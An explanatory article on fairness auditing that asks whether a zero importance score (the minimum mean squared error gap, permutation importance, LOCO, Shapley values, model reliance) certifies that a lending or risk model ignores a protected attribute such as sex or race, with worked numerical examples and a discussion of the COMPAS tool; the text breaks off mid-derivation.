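# Can a zero importance score certify that a model ignores a protected attribute?

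## What does it mean for a model to use a protected attribute?

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or an auditor forbids as a basis for a decision. Banks, employers and insurers now use predictive models to make many decisions. These models are formulas that a computer fits to records of past cases. A fairness audit checks how such a model treats different groups of people, and an auditor may want to establish that the model ignores the protected attribute altogether.

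An importance score is a number that measures how much one input matters, but what a zero means depends on which score is used. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) sorts the common scores by what a zero would mean for each. It can mean that the input has no statistical link to an outcome, that it adds nothing to a prediction, that changing it leaves the formula's value unchanged, or that it has no causal effect. These meanings agree in simple settings but often differ in realistic ones.

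As an example, a lender uses a model that takes the applicant's sex, written A (1 for a woman, 0 for a man), and a set of mostly financial inputs, written Z: income, existing debt, length of credit history, the sum requested and the postcode. The model returns a score f(A,Z) between 0 and 1, and the lender grants the loan if the score is at least 0.85. The outcome Y, observed later, is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 otherwise. The function f is fixed, so the same inputs always give the same score. The lender says the model ignores sex even though it is in the record, and the auditor must decide whether to believe that.

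### Four things "the model uses sex" can mean

The simplest kind of use is **direct use**, where the output would change if the applicant's sex changed and everything else stayed the same. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) bases its definition of fairness on this idea. Its example is an imaginary loan program, which is fair in the paper's causal sense if any two applicants who are identical except for race get the same answer. If some pairs get different answers, the paper reports the share of inputs for which changing race flips the decision. An attribute-swap test runs a model twice on the same case, changing only the protected attribute, and the swap rate is the share of cases in a given population whose decision flips.

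Comparing approval rates is a poor substitute for this test. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a program that approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% with the most savings in the other. The approval rates are equal, but the program applies a different rule to each group. A lender's model could do something similar by lowering women's scores at low incomes and raising them at high incomes.

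**Conditional association** means that women and men with the same Z tend to get different scores. Because it concerns people's scores rather than the formula, an auditor can look for it in old records without running the model. It usually occurs with direct use, because if the model receives only A and Z, only A can make the scores of two applicants with the same Z differ. But if Z included a title, Mr or Ms, no woman would have the same Z as any man. The auditor would have nobody to compare and could find no association, even if f took ten points off every woman's score. An association can also appear without direct use. If the model uses gaps in employment and the auditor's file leaves them out, women and men who look alike to the auditor can get different scores because of those gaps rather than A. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, warn that this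 danger is greatest with online lenders, whose models often use thousands of proprietary variables.

**Proxy use** means that the model relies on some other input that carries information about sex. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, separate it from its neighbours with four imaginary banks:

- One bank decides on race outright.
- Another decides on postcodes that reveal race.
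- A third also decides on postcodes, but on a selection that has nothing to do with race.
- The last one favours white postcodes and then hides the fact. It also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline, so that overall its offers show no link with race.

Datta and colleagues find proxy use in both the bank with the revealing postcodes and the one that hides them. In each, some step in the calculation predicts race and also influences the decision. An attribute-swap test on race would not detect this, since neither bank's model takes race as an input.

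*Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) describes a default model trained on real credit data using only financial variables, with all sensitive attributes removed. It reports that the influence of those variables on the predictions still differed between men and women. This suggests that gender information reaches the model, but it doesn't establish that the model uses any variable as a proxy for sex, because any input whose typical values differ between the sexes could produce such a difference.

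The remaining claim is **training use**, where the developer uses sex while fitting the model, typically to even out approval rates, and then deploys a model that takes only Z. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past employers had hired on work experience alone. The men averaged about 11 years of experience and the women about 5. An algorithm then had to equalise hiring rates without sex as an input. It used hair length instead, so some short-haired women missed out on a job and some long-haired men got one.

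They also describe the extreme case, in which the other inputs reveal sex completely, so that A = g(Z) for some function g. Then f(g(Z),Z) is formally a function of Z alone but behaves exactly like a model that takes sex as an input. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) reports something close to this in deep neural networks. When developers pushed the networks toward equal rates across groups, their last layer separated the groups, even though the attribute was not an input.

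From here on, **non-use** means the absence of direct use, that is, f(0,z) = f(1,z) for each z. Equivalently, some function of Z alone gives the same output as f. Raskutti and colleagues call this the global functional null. Of the four claims, only this one is about the model itself, and checking it requires no theory of how sex affects people's finances. The definition leaves open whether "each z" covers every input the model would accept, including an applicant with no income and a spotless forty-year credit history, or only the sort of people who actually apply. Galhotra and colleagues point out that restricting the inputs to realistic ones can hide discrimination that the full range would expose. A bank may still reasonably care only about its own customers.

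Holding everything else fixed is open to a serious objection. In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) give the example of Clara, who is refused tenure because she has published only 12 papers. Mike also has 12 papers and was also refused, so a comparison with all else equal shows no discrimination. But Clara is a mother, and research on academic careers finds that having children reduces the number of papers women publish but mostly not the number men publish. Perhaps she should instead be compared with Vincent, who has 18 papers and got tenure. The same objection applies to lending, with income in place of publications. Álvarez and Ruggieri do not argue that the all-else-equal comparison is wrong, only that it is one choice among others. Non-use adopts that comparison, so it concerns what the model does with an applicant's income and not how the income came to be what it is.

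### The statistics, on one hundred borrowers

In this example, 100 past borrowers, 50 women and 50 men, all have the same Z. We assume for now that nobody else has that profile. Ninety of them repaid. The **conditional mean** of Y given this Z is the average outcome among people who share it, here 0.90. Forty-six of the women and 44 of the men repaid, so the conditional mean given both Z and sex is 0.92 for women and 0.88 for men.

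The **conditional variance** measures how far outcomes scatter around that average by taking the mean of their squared distances from it. Ninety borrowers lie 0.1 away from 0.90 and ten lie 0.9 away, so the variance is (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09. Most of this scatter has nothing to do with sex. People with identical finances lose jobs, fall ill or come into money, and lenders can't foresee these events.

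Scores behave differently. If the model gives men with this profile 0.90 and women 0.84, the conditional mean of the score is 0.87 and its conditional variance is 0.03 squared, or 0.0009. All of that variance comes from sex, because nothing else that the model receives differs among these people. If the model ignored sex, all 100 would have the same score and the variance would be exactly zero. (In this example the model also has the facts backwards: women repay slightly more often and score lower.)

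**Conditional independence** means that, once Z is known, A gives no further information about the target. For a yes-or-no target like repayment, this means that women and men with the same Z repay at equal rates. For other targets, equal averages are not enough. Suppose the target is the percentage of the loan that the lender recovers. If, among borrowers with the same Z, every woman repaid 90%, while nine in ten men repaid everything and the rest repaid nothing, the averages would be equal, but sex would still give information about the percentage recovered.

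In practice the 100 borrowers are a sample from a larger population, so women's and men's repayment rates in the sample can differ by chance. A **hypothesis test** starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and measures how surprising the data would be if it were true. Here the presumption is that women and men with this profile repay at the same rate, and the sample shows a difference of four percentage points. If the true rate were 90% for both sexes, chance would produce a difference at least that large in about six samples out of ten, so the test gives no reason to drop the presumption. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in court. If an audit presumes compliance, the auditor has to prove a violation, whereas presuming a violation requires the company to prove compliance.

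**Confidence bounds** show how small or large an effect might be. Suppose the auditor draws 100 applicants at random from the whole population, swaps the sex on each application, and sees four decisions flip. The estimated swap rate is 4%. The 95% lower confidence bound is about 1.4%, because if that were the true rate, only one sample in twenty would show four or more flips. The 95% upper confidence bound is about 8.9%, because at that rate only one sample in twenty would show four or fewer. The lower bound supports a claim that the model uses sex at least that much, and the upper bound supports a claim that it uses sex at most that much. To clear a model, an auditor therefore needs the upper bound and a tolerance, which is the largest amount of use the auditor agreed before the audit to treat as none. With a tolerance of 10%, this model passes. With a tolerance of 5%, the estimate is below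 the tolerance but the upper bound is above it, so 100 cases are too few to settle the matter.

### What the auditor has to work with

Some auditors get the model's code and its weights, the numerical settings produced by training. They can then check whether sex enters the calculation at all, so Datta and colleagues regard direct use as easy to recognise. This is true of a short formula, but a model made of a thousand decision trees might use sex in hundreds of them, with effects that partly cancel. An auditor can learn more from running such a model than from reading it.

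Other auditors can only query the model, choosing the inputs and seeing the outputs. This is enough for an attribute-swap test. Cen and Alur argue that every audit should have at least this access. Queries let the auditor try cases that have not yet occurred, and the outputs come from the trained model itself, whereas the same training data or design could have produced many different models.

An auditor who has only logs, rows of past inputs and outputs, is in the weakest position. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) studies such an auditor, who has a pool of cases that the model has already labelled and cannot add to it. New York City's rules for bias audits of automated hiring tools also call for historical data, and they allow invented test cases only where there is too little historical data. Logs don't contain the same applicant twice with the sex changed, so the auditor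 has to hope they include a woman and a man with the same Z.

Real logs are also incomplete. Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 loans from a large US online lender and had unusually good data, including every variable used by the underwriting model and each borrower's monthly repayments. But the lender withheld the risk score, so they had to train a substitute model. The data also did not record borrowers' sex, because US law bars such lenders from collecting it, and the platform had instead estimated it from first names. In the notation of the running case, they had complete data on Z and Y, but only an estimate of A and a substitute for f.

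The usual labels for these positions are unreliable, so it is safer to state what the auditor has access to. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, use "black-box" for the right to query and "white-box" for full access to the system. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* applies "black-box" to a fixed pool of logs, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classifies logs as "grey-box".

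More access does not improve every audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and had simulated auditors estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. The number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model mattered more than access to the internals. But non-use concerns individual pairs rather than averages, so moving from logs to queries should matter more when testing for it. The form of the output also matters. If a swap lowers a score from 0.90 to 0.87 without changing the loan decision, an auditor who sees only decisions will miss it. Raw scores also reduced the number of samples needed to audit one model's approval-rate gap in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), from an average of 2,349 with decisions alone to 708.

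### The question

Auditors ask whether a model uses a protected attribute largely because the law forbids such use. Regulation B of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forbids lenders to take a prohibited basis into account in any system for evaluating creditworthiness. The CFPB's current commentary covers neutral criteria only where they serve as intentional proxies. Rouzer (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations sued in October 2026 over the bureau's narrowing of the regulation, but the ban on direct use is the older and more firmly established part.

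An auditor might use an importance score called the minimum mean squared error gap, or mMSE gap, to try to prove that a lender has kept to that ban. The gap measures how much a variable improves the best possible prediction of a target once all the other recorded variables are known, and it is exactly zero when the target is conditionally independent of that variable given the others. Whether a computed gap of zero for sex certifies that f(0,z) = f(1,z) depends on whether the target was repayment or the model's own score. It also depends on whether any calculation from a finite sample can show that a quantity is zero, or only that it is small.

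## What does the minimum mean squared error gap measure, and when is it zero?

Suppose a forecaster has to guess a number T, called the target, for each applicant, and the penalty for a wrong guess is the square of the error. T could be the outcome Y or the model's own score f(A,Z). If the forecaster knows only Z, the guess with the lowest average penalty is the conditional mean of T given Z, written E[T|Z]. If the forecaster also knows A, the best guess is E[T|A,Z]. Zhang and Janson (2020), in *Floodgate*, define the minimum mean squared error gap as the difference between the two average penalties:

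gap = E[(T − E[T|Z])²] − E[(T − E[T|A,Z])²]

"Minimum" refers to the best possible guesses. These use the true population averages, so the gap does not depend on a sample or on the choice of algorithm. The gap is never negative, because a forecaster who knows A can always ignore it.

For example, let A and Z be two independent fair coins and let T be a yes-or-no event. When Z = 0, the event happens 20% of the time whatever A is. When Z = 1, it happens 40% of the time if A = 0 and 60% of the time if A = 1. The best guess for an event with probability p is p, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). If we know both A and Z, the errors in the four equally likely cases are 0.16, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, which average 0.200. If we know only Z, the best guesses are 0.2 and 0.5 and the errors are 0.16 and 0.25, which average 0.205. The gap is therefore 0.005. Knowing A removes very little of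 the error because nearly all of it comes from chance.

### Other ways to write it

Zhang and Janson list three more expressions for the same number:

- **Lost explained variance:** Var(E[T|A,Z]) − Var(E[T|Z]). This is how much less of the variation in T a forecaster can explain without A.
- **Half a squared difference:** ½ E[(E[T|A=a₁,Z] − E[T|A=a₂,Z])²], where a₁ and a₂ are two independent draws of A from among people with the same Z.
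- **Compact form:** E[Var(E[T|A,Z] | Z)]. This is the variance of the conditional mean among people with the same Z, averaged over all values of Z.

To see why they agree, write m for E[T|A,Z] and split the error of the forecaster who knows only Z into (T − m) and (m − E[T|Z]). At each combination of A and Z, the first part averages zero and the second is constant, so their product averages zero and the mean squared error is the sum of the two average squares. The average of (T − m)² is the mean squared error of the forecaster who also knows A. Subtracting it leaves the average of (m − E[T|Z])².

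E[T|Z] is the average of m among people with the same Z, so the remaining term is the variance of m within each such group, averaged over the groups, which is the compact form. The total variance of m equals this within-group variance plus the variance of the group averages, which gives the first expression on the list. The half-squared-difference form holds because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from any distribution is twice its variance.

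This method also gives 0.005 for the coins. When Z = 0, the two conditional means are equal, so the difference is zero. When Z = 1, two draws of A differ half the time, and when they differ, the squared difference is 0.2² = 0.04. The mean squared difference is therefore 0.02, and half of that is 0.01. Averaging over the two values of Z gives 0.005.

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) gives a longer list of equivalent forms, but the first, E[Var(T|Z)], is wrong in general. It equals the gap only if A and Z determine T exactly. For the coins it is 0.205, about forty times the gap.

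For an attribute with two values, the compact form is the average of p(1 − p)d² over Z, where p is the share of women among people with a given Z and d is the difference between the women's and men's conditional means. For the hundred borrowers with identical finances, p is 0.5 and d is 0.04 for repayment, so that profile contributes 0.25 × 0.04² = 0.0004 to the gap. For the score, d is 0.06 and the contribution is 0.0009. Zhang and Janson note that the square root of the gap has the same units as T. With equal numbers of women and men, the square root is half the difference in means, or 0.03 for the score.

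The formula also shows that models that treat women very differently can have the same gap. Suppose half the people with each profile are women. A model that shifts every woman's score by 0.05 then has a gap of 0.000625, and so does a model that shifts women's scores by 0.50 but only in profiles that cover 1% of applicants. The gap also depends on the proportion of women in each profile. If women are only 1% of the people with a given profile, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, and the same shift in their scores adds about 25 times less to the gap.

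### The exact condition for zero

Every term in that average is a squared difference times a share, so differences in opposite directions can't cancel. The gap is zero if and only if E[T|A,Z] = E[T|Z], except for combinations of A and Z that have probability zero. In the lending case, this means women and men have the same average target at every value of Z where both occur.

This is weaker than conditional independence, because it concerns only the average. In the earlier example of loan recoveries (90% from every woman, all or nothing from each man), the averages are equal and the gap is zero, although sex and the recovery are not independent. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar case, in which one input sets the centre of a bell curve and another sets only its width. The best guess under squared error uses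 only the first input.

For a yes-or-no target, the two conditions are equivalent because the mean determines the whole distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues extend the equivalence to other targets by assuming that T equals its conditional mean plus noise independent of all the inputs. This assumption, which they call standard, fails for the loan recoveries, where the noise depends on sex.

Zhang and Janson describe a stricter version of the gap. For a function g of the target T, they divide the gap for g(T) by the variance of g(T), so that the scale doesn't matter. The stricter gap is the supremum of this ratio, roughly its largest value over all choices of g. If the choices include every bounded continuous function, it is zero only under conditional independence. In the loan example, if g is 1 at a recovery of 90% and 0 at recoveries of 0% and 100%, g(T) reproduces the borrower's sex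 exactly. The supremum is therefore 1, the highest value possible, although the ordinary gap is zero.

*A simple measure of conditional dependence* (2019), by Azadkia and Chatterjee, defines a coefficient that does the same without searching over functions. It replaces T with yes-or-no questions of the form "is T at least t?", computes the gap for each, and averages these gaps over thresholds t drawn from the distribution of T. It then divides by the average, over the same thresholds, of the variance in the answers that remains once Z is known. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 if and only if T and A are conditionally independent given Z. For the loan recoveries, with equal numbers of women and men, it is about 0.68. For a yes-or-no target, it is the gap divided by E[Var(T|Z)], which for the coins is 0.005/0.205, or about 0.024.

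However, this coefficient is a poor fit for a deterministic model's score. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that it equals 1 whenever A and Z together determine the target but Z alone does not. It would therefore be 1 for any score that depended on sex even slightly among people with the same Z. If Z alone determines the target, as it would for a score that ignored sex, the coefficient is zero divided by zero and so undefined.

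A third option is to have the forecaster state a full probability distribution and to score it by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. A zero gap then again requires conditional independence. Raskutti and colleagues attribute the weakness to squared error itself, which a forecaster can minimize by getting only the average right.

### The same quantity in sensitivity analysis

Engineers knew the gap under another name long before auditors took an interest in it. Sensitivity analysis studies how the inputs of a computer model, such as a simulation of a river or the atmosphere, affect its output. One of its standard tools is the total-order Sobol index, which Homma and Saltelli introduced in 1996. Aufiero and Janson (2022), in *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate*, write it for a deterministic model f as

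E[Var(f(A,Z) | Z)] / Var(f(A,Z))

A deterministic model's output is fixed once all its inputs are known, so its conditional mean given those inputs is the output itself. The numerator of the index is therefore the mMSE gap with T = f(A,Z), and the index is that gap divided by the output's total variance.

A total-order index measures an input's effect both alone and in combination with other inputs. Consider a model whose output is the conditional mean from the coin example: 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Averaged over Z, changing A from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.3 to 0.4. This accounts for a variance of 0.0025, or 9% of the output's variance, and that share is called the first-order index. The total-order index is 18%, because A has no effect when Z = 0 and twice its average effect when Z = 1. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies both kinds of index to fairness. The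 total-order index is the better one for an auditor, because opposite effects in different profiles can't cancel in it.

The numerator is usually estimated by running the model on pairs of cases with the same Z and independently drawn values of A, then taking half the mean squared difference between the outputs. This is similar to an attribute-swap test, except that A is redrawn instead of flipped.

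*Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) states that an input's total-order index is zero if and only if the model does not include that input. This holds when the inputs vary independently, as engineers often arrange, but it can fail when one input determines another. For example, if Z includes the title Mr or Ms, the index for sex is zero no matter how the formula uses sex.

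### What zero means for other importance scores

Auditors may be given other scores instead of the gap, and zeros of these scores have different meanings. In the table, A "matters" if the target's conditional mean depends on A among people with the same Z. It "adds nothing" if the target is independent of A given Z.

| Score | Can it be zero when A matters? | Can it be non-zero when A adds nothing? |
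|---|---|---|
| Expected conditional covariance | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, with the best possible predictors | No | No |
| Leave-one-covariate-out, with a limited class of models | Yes | Yes |
| Permutation importance of a given model | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, based on the lowest achievable squared error | No | Yes |

The **expected conditional covariance** measures whether T tends to rise with A among people with the same Z, averaged over all values of Z. Unlike the gap, it keeps the sign of each difference, so opposite differences can cancel. Suppose a lender lowers women's scores by 0.05 at low incomes and raises them by 0.05 at high incomes, with half the applicants in each band and equal numbers of women and men in both. The covariances in the two bands are −0.0125 and +0.0125, which average to zero, but the gap is 0.000625. With a two-valued attribute, a false zero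 can only come from this kind of cancellation between profiles. With a numerical attribute such as age, the covariance can also be zero within a single profile, for example if the model penalises the young and the old equally.

**Leave-one-covariate-out importance** (LOCO) is the increase in error when someone refits a model without the variable. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, show that LOCO equals the gap when it uses squared error and the true conditional means. With a limited class of models, LOCO can be positive when the gap is zero. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which one input is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the second input and the target both equal its square. The second input adds no information, because the first determines it, but if the analyst fits only linear models, dropping the second input raises the error from zero to about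 0.09. LOCO can also be zero when the gap is positive. Suppose the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise. The best linear formula predicts 0.5 with or without the second coin, so LOCO is zero, although the two coins together determine the target.

Verdinelli and Wasserman worry more about correlation. If T is linear and includes a term βA, LOCO equals β² times the average variance of A given the other inputs Z. As Z predicts A more accurately, that variance shrinks, and so does LOCO, even if β is large. They suggest dividing LOCO by that variance, which recovers β² unless the variance is zero. They also consider the value LOCO would take if A and Z were independent. Computing it requires estimates for combinations of inputs that are rare in the data, and they warn that such estimates can be badly biased.

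**Permutation importance** measures how much a model's prediction error rises when the A column is shuffled across the records and the model is left unchanged. Ewald and colleagues construct a model whose prediction is X₁ − X₂, where X₂ is an exact copy of X₁ and neither is related to the outcome. The prediction is always zero until X₁ is shuffled, which raises the mean squared error from 1 to 3. This rise wrongly suggests that X₁ is related to the outcome, but it correctly shows that the formula responds to X₁, which is what an auditor of the formula would want to know.

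A false zero is just as easy to construct. Suppose a lender takes ten points off every woman's score in a population where sex is unrelated both to repayment and to Z. Shuffling the sex column moves the undeserved deductions to other people without changing the average error, so the permutation importance of sex is zero.

Ewald and colleagues hold that this score can't show whether a variable adds anything to the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that, for the best possible predictor, the score is zero exactly when the variable is conditionally independent of the target, provided their noise assumption holds and no input is an exact function of the rest. The two results are compatible, but auditors examine fitted models, which are rarely the best possible. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model gave two nearly identical and irrelevant inputs coefficients of 0.36 and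 −0.36, and both appeared relevant under permutation importance.

An importance score may differ in size from the gap even if both are zero in the same cases. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) cites a proof that permutation importance converges to a sum of three components, only one of which is the total Sobol index. Shuffling A only among people with the same Z removes this problem, and the resulting score for the best possible predictor is exactly twice the gap.

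**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and each input's value is a weighted average of how much it improves the prediction when added to each possible subset of the others. Most of those subsets leave out inputs that the real forecaster would have. If repayment depends only on income and women earn less on average, sex helps a forecaster who can't see income, so it gets a positive value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs that have a correlation of 0.6, only one of which affects the target. In the population, the irrelevant input gets 18% of the explained variance, which is the average of the 36% it explains on its own and the 0% it adds once the other input is known.

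A zero Shapley value of this kind implies a zero gap. Extra information never makes the best possible prediction worse, so no term in the average can be negative, and the average is zero only if every term is zero. Few protected attributes would have a Shapley value of zero, since they are usually correlated with something useful. Shapley values can also be based on how the model's output changes when someone sets its inputs by hand, and then the terms can be positive or negative. Raskutti and colleagues point out that these terms can cancel and give a zero for an input that the model uses, though they know of no evidence that this happens often.

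## Does a zero measured on the real-world outcome say anything about the model?

The gap for repayment depends on who applies, what their records contain and how often they repay, not on the lender's formula f. Two lenders serving the same population would have the same gap for Y even if one's model ignored sex and the other's used only sex. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) calls this kind of quantity intrinsic importance and contrasts it with how much a given algorithm uses a variable. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) likewise treats it as a property of the population distribution, not of any fitted algorithm.

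The gap for Y can therefore be zero even when a model uses sex directly. Let sex A and credit history Z be independent fair coins, and suppose that people repay with probability 0.05 + 0.5Z whatever their sex. Once Z is known, sex doesn't help predict repayment, so the gap for Y is 0. The lender deploys f = 0.5Z + 0.1A, which scores women 0.1 higher than men with the same history, so swapping the sex on any application would change its score. Among people with the same history, the variance of the score is 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025, which is the gap for the output.

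A positive gap for the real-world outcome doesn't show that the model uses the attribute, either. In the earlier coin example, let T be repayment, so that the gap for Y is 0.005. A lender that never asks for A could score everyone at 0.2 or 0.5 according to Z alone. The gap for its output is zero, but an auditor who relied on the gap for Y would accuse it of using a variable it doesn't have. Here the 0.005 measures the accuracy the lender gives up by not using sex.

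### What equal best errors show

Raskutti and colleagues make the same point more generally by defining a "risk-based null". Risk here means expected loss, and a variable is null if the lowest risk a class of prediction functions can reach is the same with or without it. The definition depends on the population, the class of functions and the loss, but not on any deployed model. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, object on similar grounds to leave-one-covariate-out importance, which depends on two models and so doesn't measure how much either one relies on the variable.

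Lemma 2 of Raskutti and colleagues gives conditions under which the best risk with A equals the best risk without it exactly when the target is independent of A given Z. Forecasts must be full probability distributions, and the class of forecasts must contain the true distribution of the target given A and Z. The true distribution must be the only one that gets the best expected score under the scoring rule. Finally, if the two best risks are equal, some forecast in the class that uses only Z must achieve that risk, not merely approach it.

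If the target is independent of A given Z, the true distribution depends only on Z, so a forecaster without A can use it and reach the same minimum. Conversely, if the minimums are equal, some forecast based on Z alone is optimal. Only the true distribution is optimal, so it doesn't depend on A.

Squared error does not meet these conditions because the best guess under it is only the conditional mean, as the loan recoveries showed. This makes no difference for a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment.

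A zero for Y therefore shows at most that sex carries no further information about repayment, but not whether the model uses sex. If the model turned out to use sex, the lender could not defend that use on grounds of accuracy.

### How good would the model have to be?

We might still learn something about the model from a zero for Y, because lenders usually train their models to predict repayment. If the gap for Y is zero, the best possible predictor ignores sex, and a model that matched it exactly would ignore sex too.

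If the gap for Y is zero, a model that comes close to the best prediction of Y has a gap for the output no larger than its excess error, the amount by which its error exceeds the lowest achievable error. The gap for the output is the lowest mean squared error with which any attribute-blind predictor, meaning a function of Z alone, can reproduce the score f. One such function is E[Y|Z]. When the gap for Y is zero, E[Y|Z] is also the best prediction of Y from A and Z together, so its mean squared distance from f equals the model's excess error.

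In the first example, the lowest achievable error is 0.1475 and the lender's model has an error of 0.1500. The difference, 0.0025, equals the gap for the output. The model adds 0.1 to every woman's score, yet its error is less than 2% above the lowest achievable. To rule out use of the protected attribute of this size, an auditor would have to know the lowest achievable error to about the third decimal place and that the gap for Y is zero.

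In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested whether trained models learn to ignore a useless input. The target was the square of one input plus noise, and a second, irrelevant input had a correlation with the first that ranged from 0 to 0.9. Across a large set of standard methods, the permutation importance of the irrelevant input tended to zero. The exceptions were support vector regression and nearest-neighbour prediction, which still depended on it slightly at very high correlations.

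This is decent evidence about models trained on the true outcome with plenty of data. But a lender might have trained its model on loan officers' past decisions, or added a rule by hand afterwards. The measure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when the two inputs are uncorrelated, the irrelevant one has an expected permutation importance of zero on fresh data for any model, including one that uses it heavily.

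### Why the deployed model's errors can miss use

Fisher and colleagues express permutation importance as a ratio called **model reliance**, which is the expected loss of a fixed model f after shuffling A, divided by its original expected loss. A ratio of 1 means that shuffling A doesn't change the expected loss. Unlike the gap for Y, model reliance is a property of f. But the loss still compares f's predictions with the outcome, so model reliance detects f's use of A only if that use affects accuracy.

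Permutation importance missed the earlier ten-point deduction from women's scores for this reason, and it can miss a model's use of sex even when the model uses nothing else. Suppose Y is independent of A and the model returns 0.4 for every man and 0.6 for every woman, whatever else is in their files. With equal numbers of men and women, the mean squared error is 0.26 both before and after shuffling, so the model's reliance on sex is 1. Yet a lender that approved scores of at least 0.5 would lend to every woman and no man.

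Independence explains the result. If A is independent of Y and Z together, shuffled records have the same distribution as the originals, so the expected loss can't change for any model or any loss function.

Even this much independence isn't necessary. For a linear model with coefficients β_A and β_Z, a result from Fisher and colleagues gives, under squared error,

reliance = 1 + (2β_A / original loss) × (Cov(Y,A) − β_Z Cov(Z,A))

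Suppose average repayment rises with income at slope b, and sex makes no difference once income is known. Then Cov(Y,A) = b Cov(Z,A). If the lender has the slope right (β_Z = b), the last bracket is zero. The lender could then add a bonus of any size to men's scores and the reliance would still be 1, even if men and women had very different incomes.

Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version, which swaps A only between people with the same Z. This avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but if Y is independent of A given Z, the swaps leave the distribution of the records unchanged, so every model has a conditional reliance of exactly 1.

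Reliance can also fall below 1. In the earlier example of a hundred borrowers with identical finances, women repaid slightly more often than men, but the model gave them 0.84 instead of 0.90. The model's mean squared error is 0.0930, and breaking the link between sex and repayment lowers it to 0.0918, so reliance is about 0.99. An auditor who took any value up to 1 as a sign of no reliance would clear this model even though it lowers every woman's score.

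### Ranges over many good models

Fisher and colleagues developed model reliance mainly to study a different problem. Many models can predict about equally well while relying on different variables, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. They consider every model in a chosen class whose loss is within a set margin of a reference model's, and call the range from the lowest to the highest reliance among them **model class reliance**.

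They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They could not examine the tool, but they had public records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their COMPAS scores for violent reoffending. They fitted flexible models to predict the score from age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. Among models whose loss was within about 10% of the reference, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on the other three variables ranged from 1.77 to 3.61.

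To apply the range to COMPAS, Fisher and colleagues had to assume that their class contained at least one good model that relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS relied on them or on unrecorded proxies. On that assumption, their 95% confidence interval has an upper limit of 1.73 for COMPAS's reliance. They concluded that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one.

The assumption matters a lot. In the paper's simulations, when the real relationship was curved enough, intervals built from linear models covered the true reliance less often than intended, largely because no good linear model had that same reliance.

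The range is informative about a particular model only if that model is in the set or has the same reliance as a model in the set. Even then, a lower end of 1 means only that some good model can do without the variable, and that may not be the deployed model.

An upper end of 1 doesn't establish that the models ignore the attribute either, although it sounds much stronger. In the first example, sex is independent of credit history and repayment together, so every model has a reliance of exactly 1 and the range is [1, 1] for any class. With a 10% margin around the best predictor, the set of good linear models still includes f = 0.5Z + 0.1A, which uses sex.

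*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) extends these ranges to data with important variables missing. The analyst supplies two limits. The first is on how badly the true prediction rule for people who share a value of the missing variable may perform across the whole population. The second is on how much a variable's importance may differ between such groups. The method widens the range to allow for both, and for sampling error. In experiments on four datasets with a known answer, the intervals covered the true importance at least as often as intended. Those experiments used the correct values of both limits, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

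Their case study uses credit records from the scoring company FICO. One variable, a risk score that banks buy from outside agencies, mattered to every near-optimal model of repayment. But the data omit income and other information. The best model misclassified 29% of applicants. If the analyst also considers models that misclassify up to 32%, the outside score's range of importance includes zero, so other information might replace it.

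This finding is about what is needed to predict repayment. Donnelly and colleagues put bounds on a variable's importance to the true conditional mean of the outcome, given both recorded and missing variables. A bank could base its decisions entirely on the outside score whether or not the range between those bounds included zero.

### Making the decision the target

The remedy is to predict the decision-maker's decision instead of the later outcome. The COMPAS study had already done this by using the score as its target. Vebman (2023) builds a general measure on this approach in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*. The measure is intended mainly for human decision-makers, whose decisions cannot be rerun on altered cases.

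Write D for the decision and m(A,Z) for its conditional mean. Let A′ be the sex of another person drawn at random. Vebman compares two mean squared errors:

- **Reliance:** r = E[(D − m(A′,Z))²]
- **Baseline:** b = E[(D − m(A,Z))²]

The same way of splitting the error that produced the gap's compact form gives

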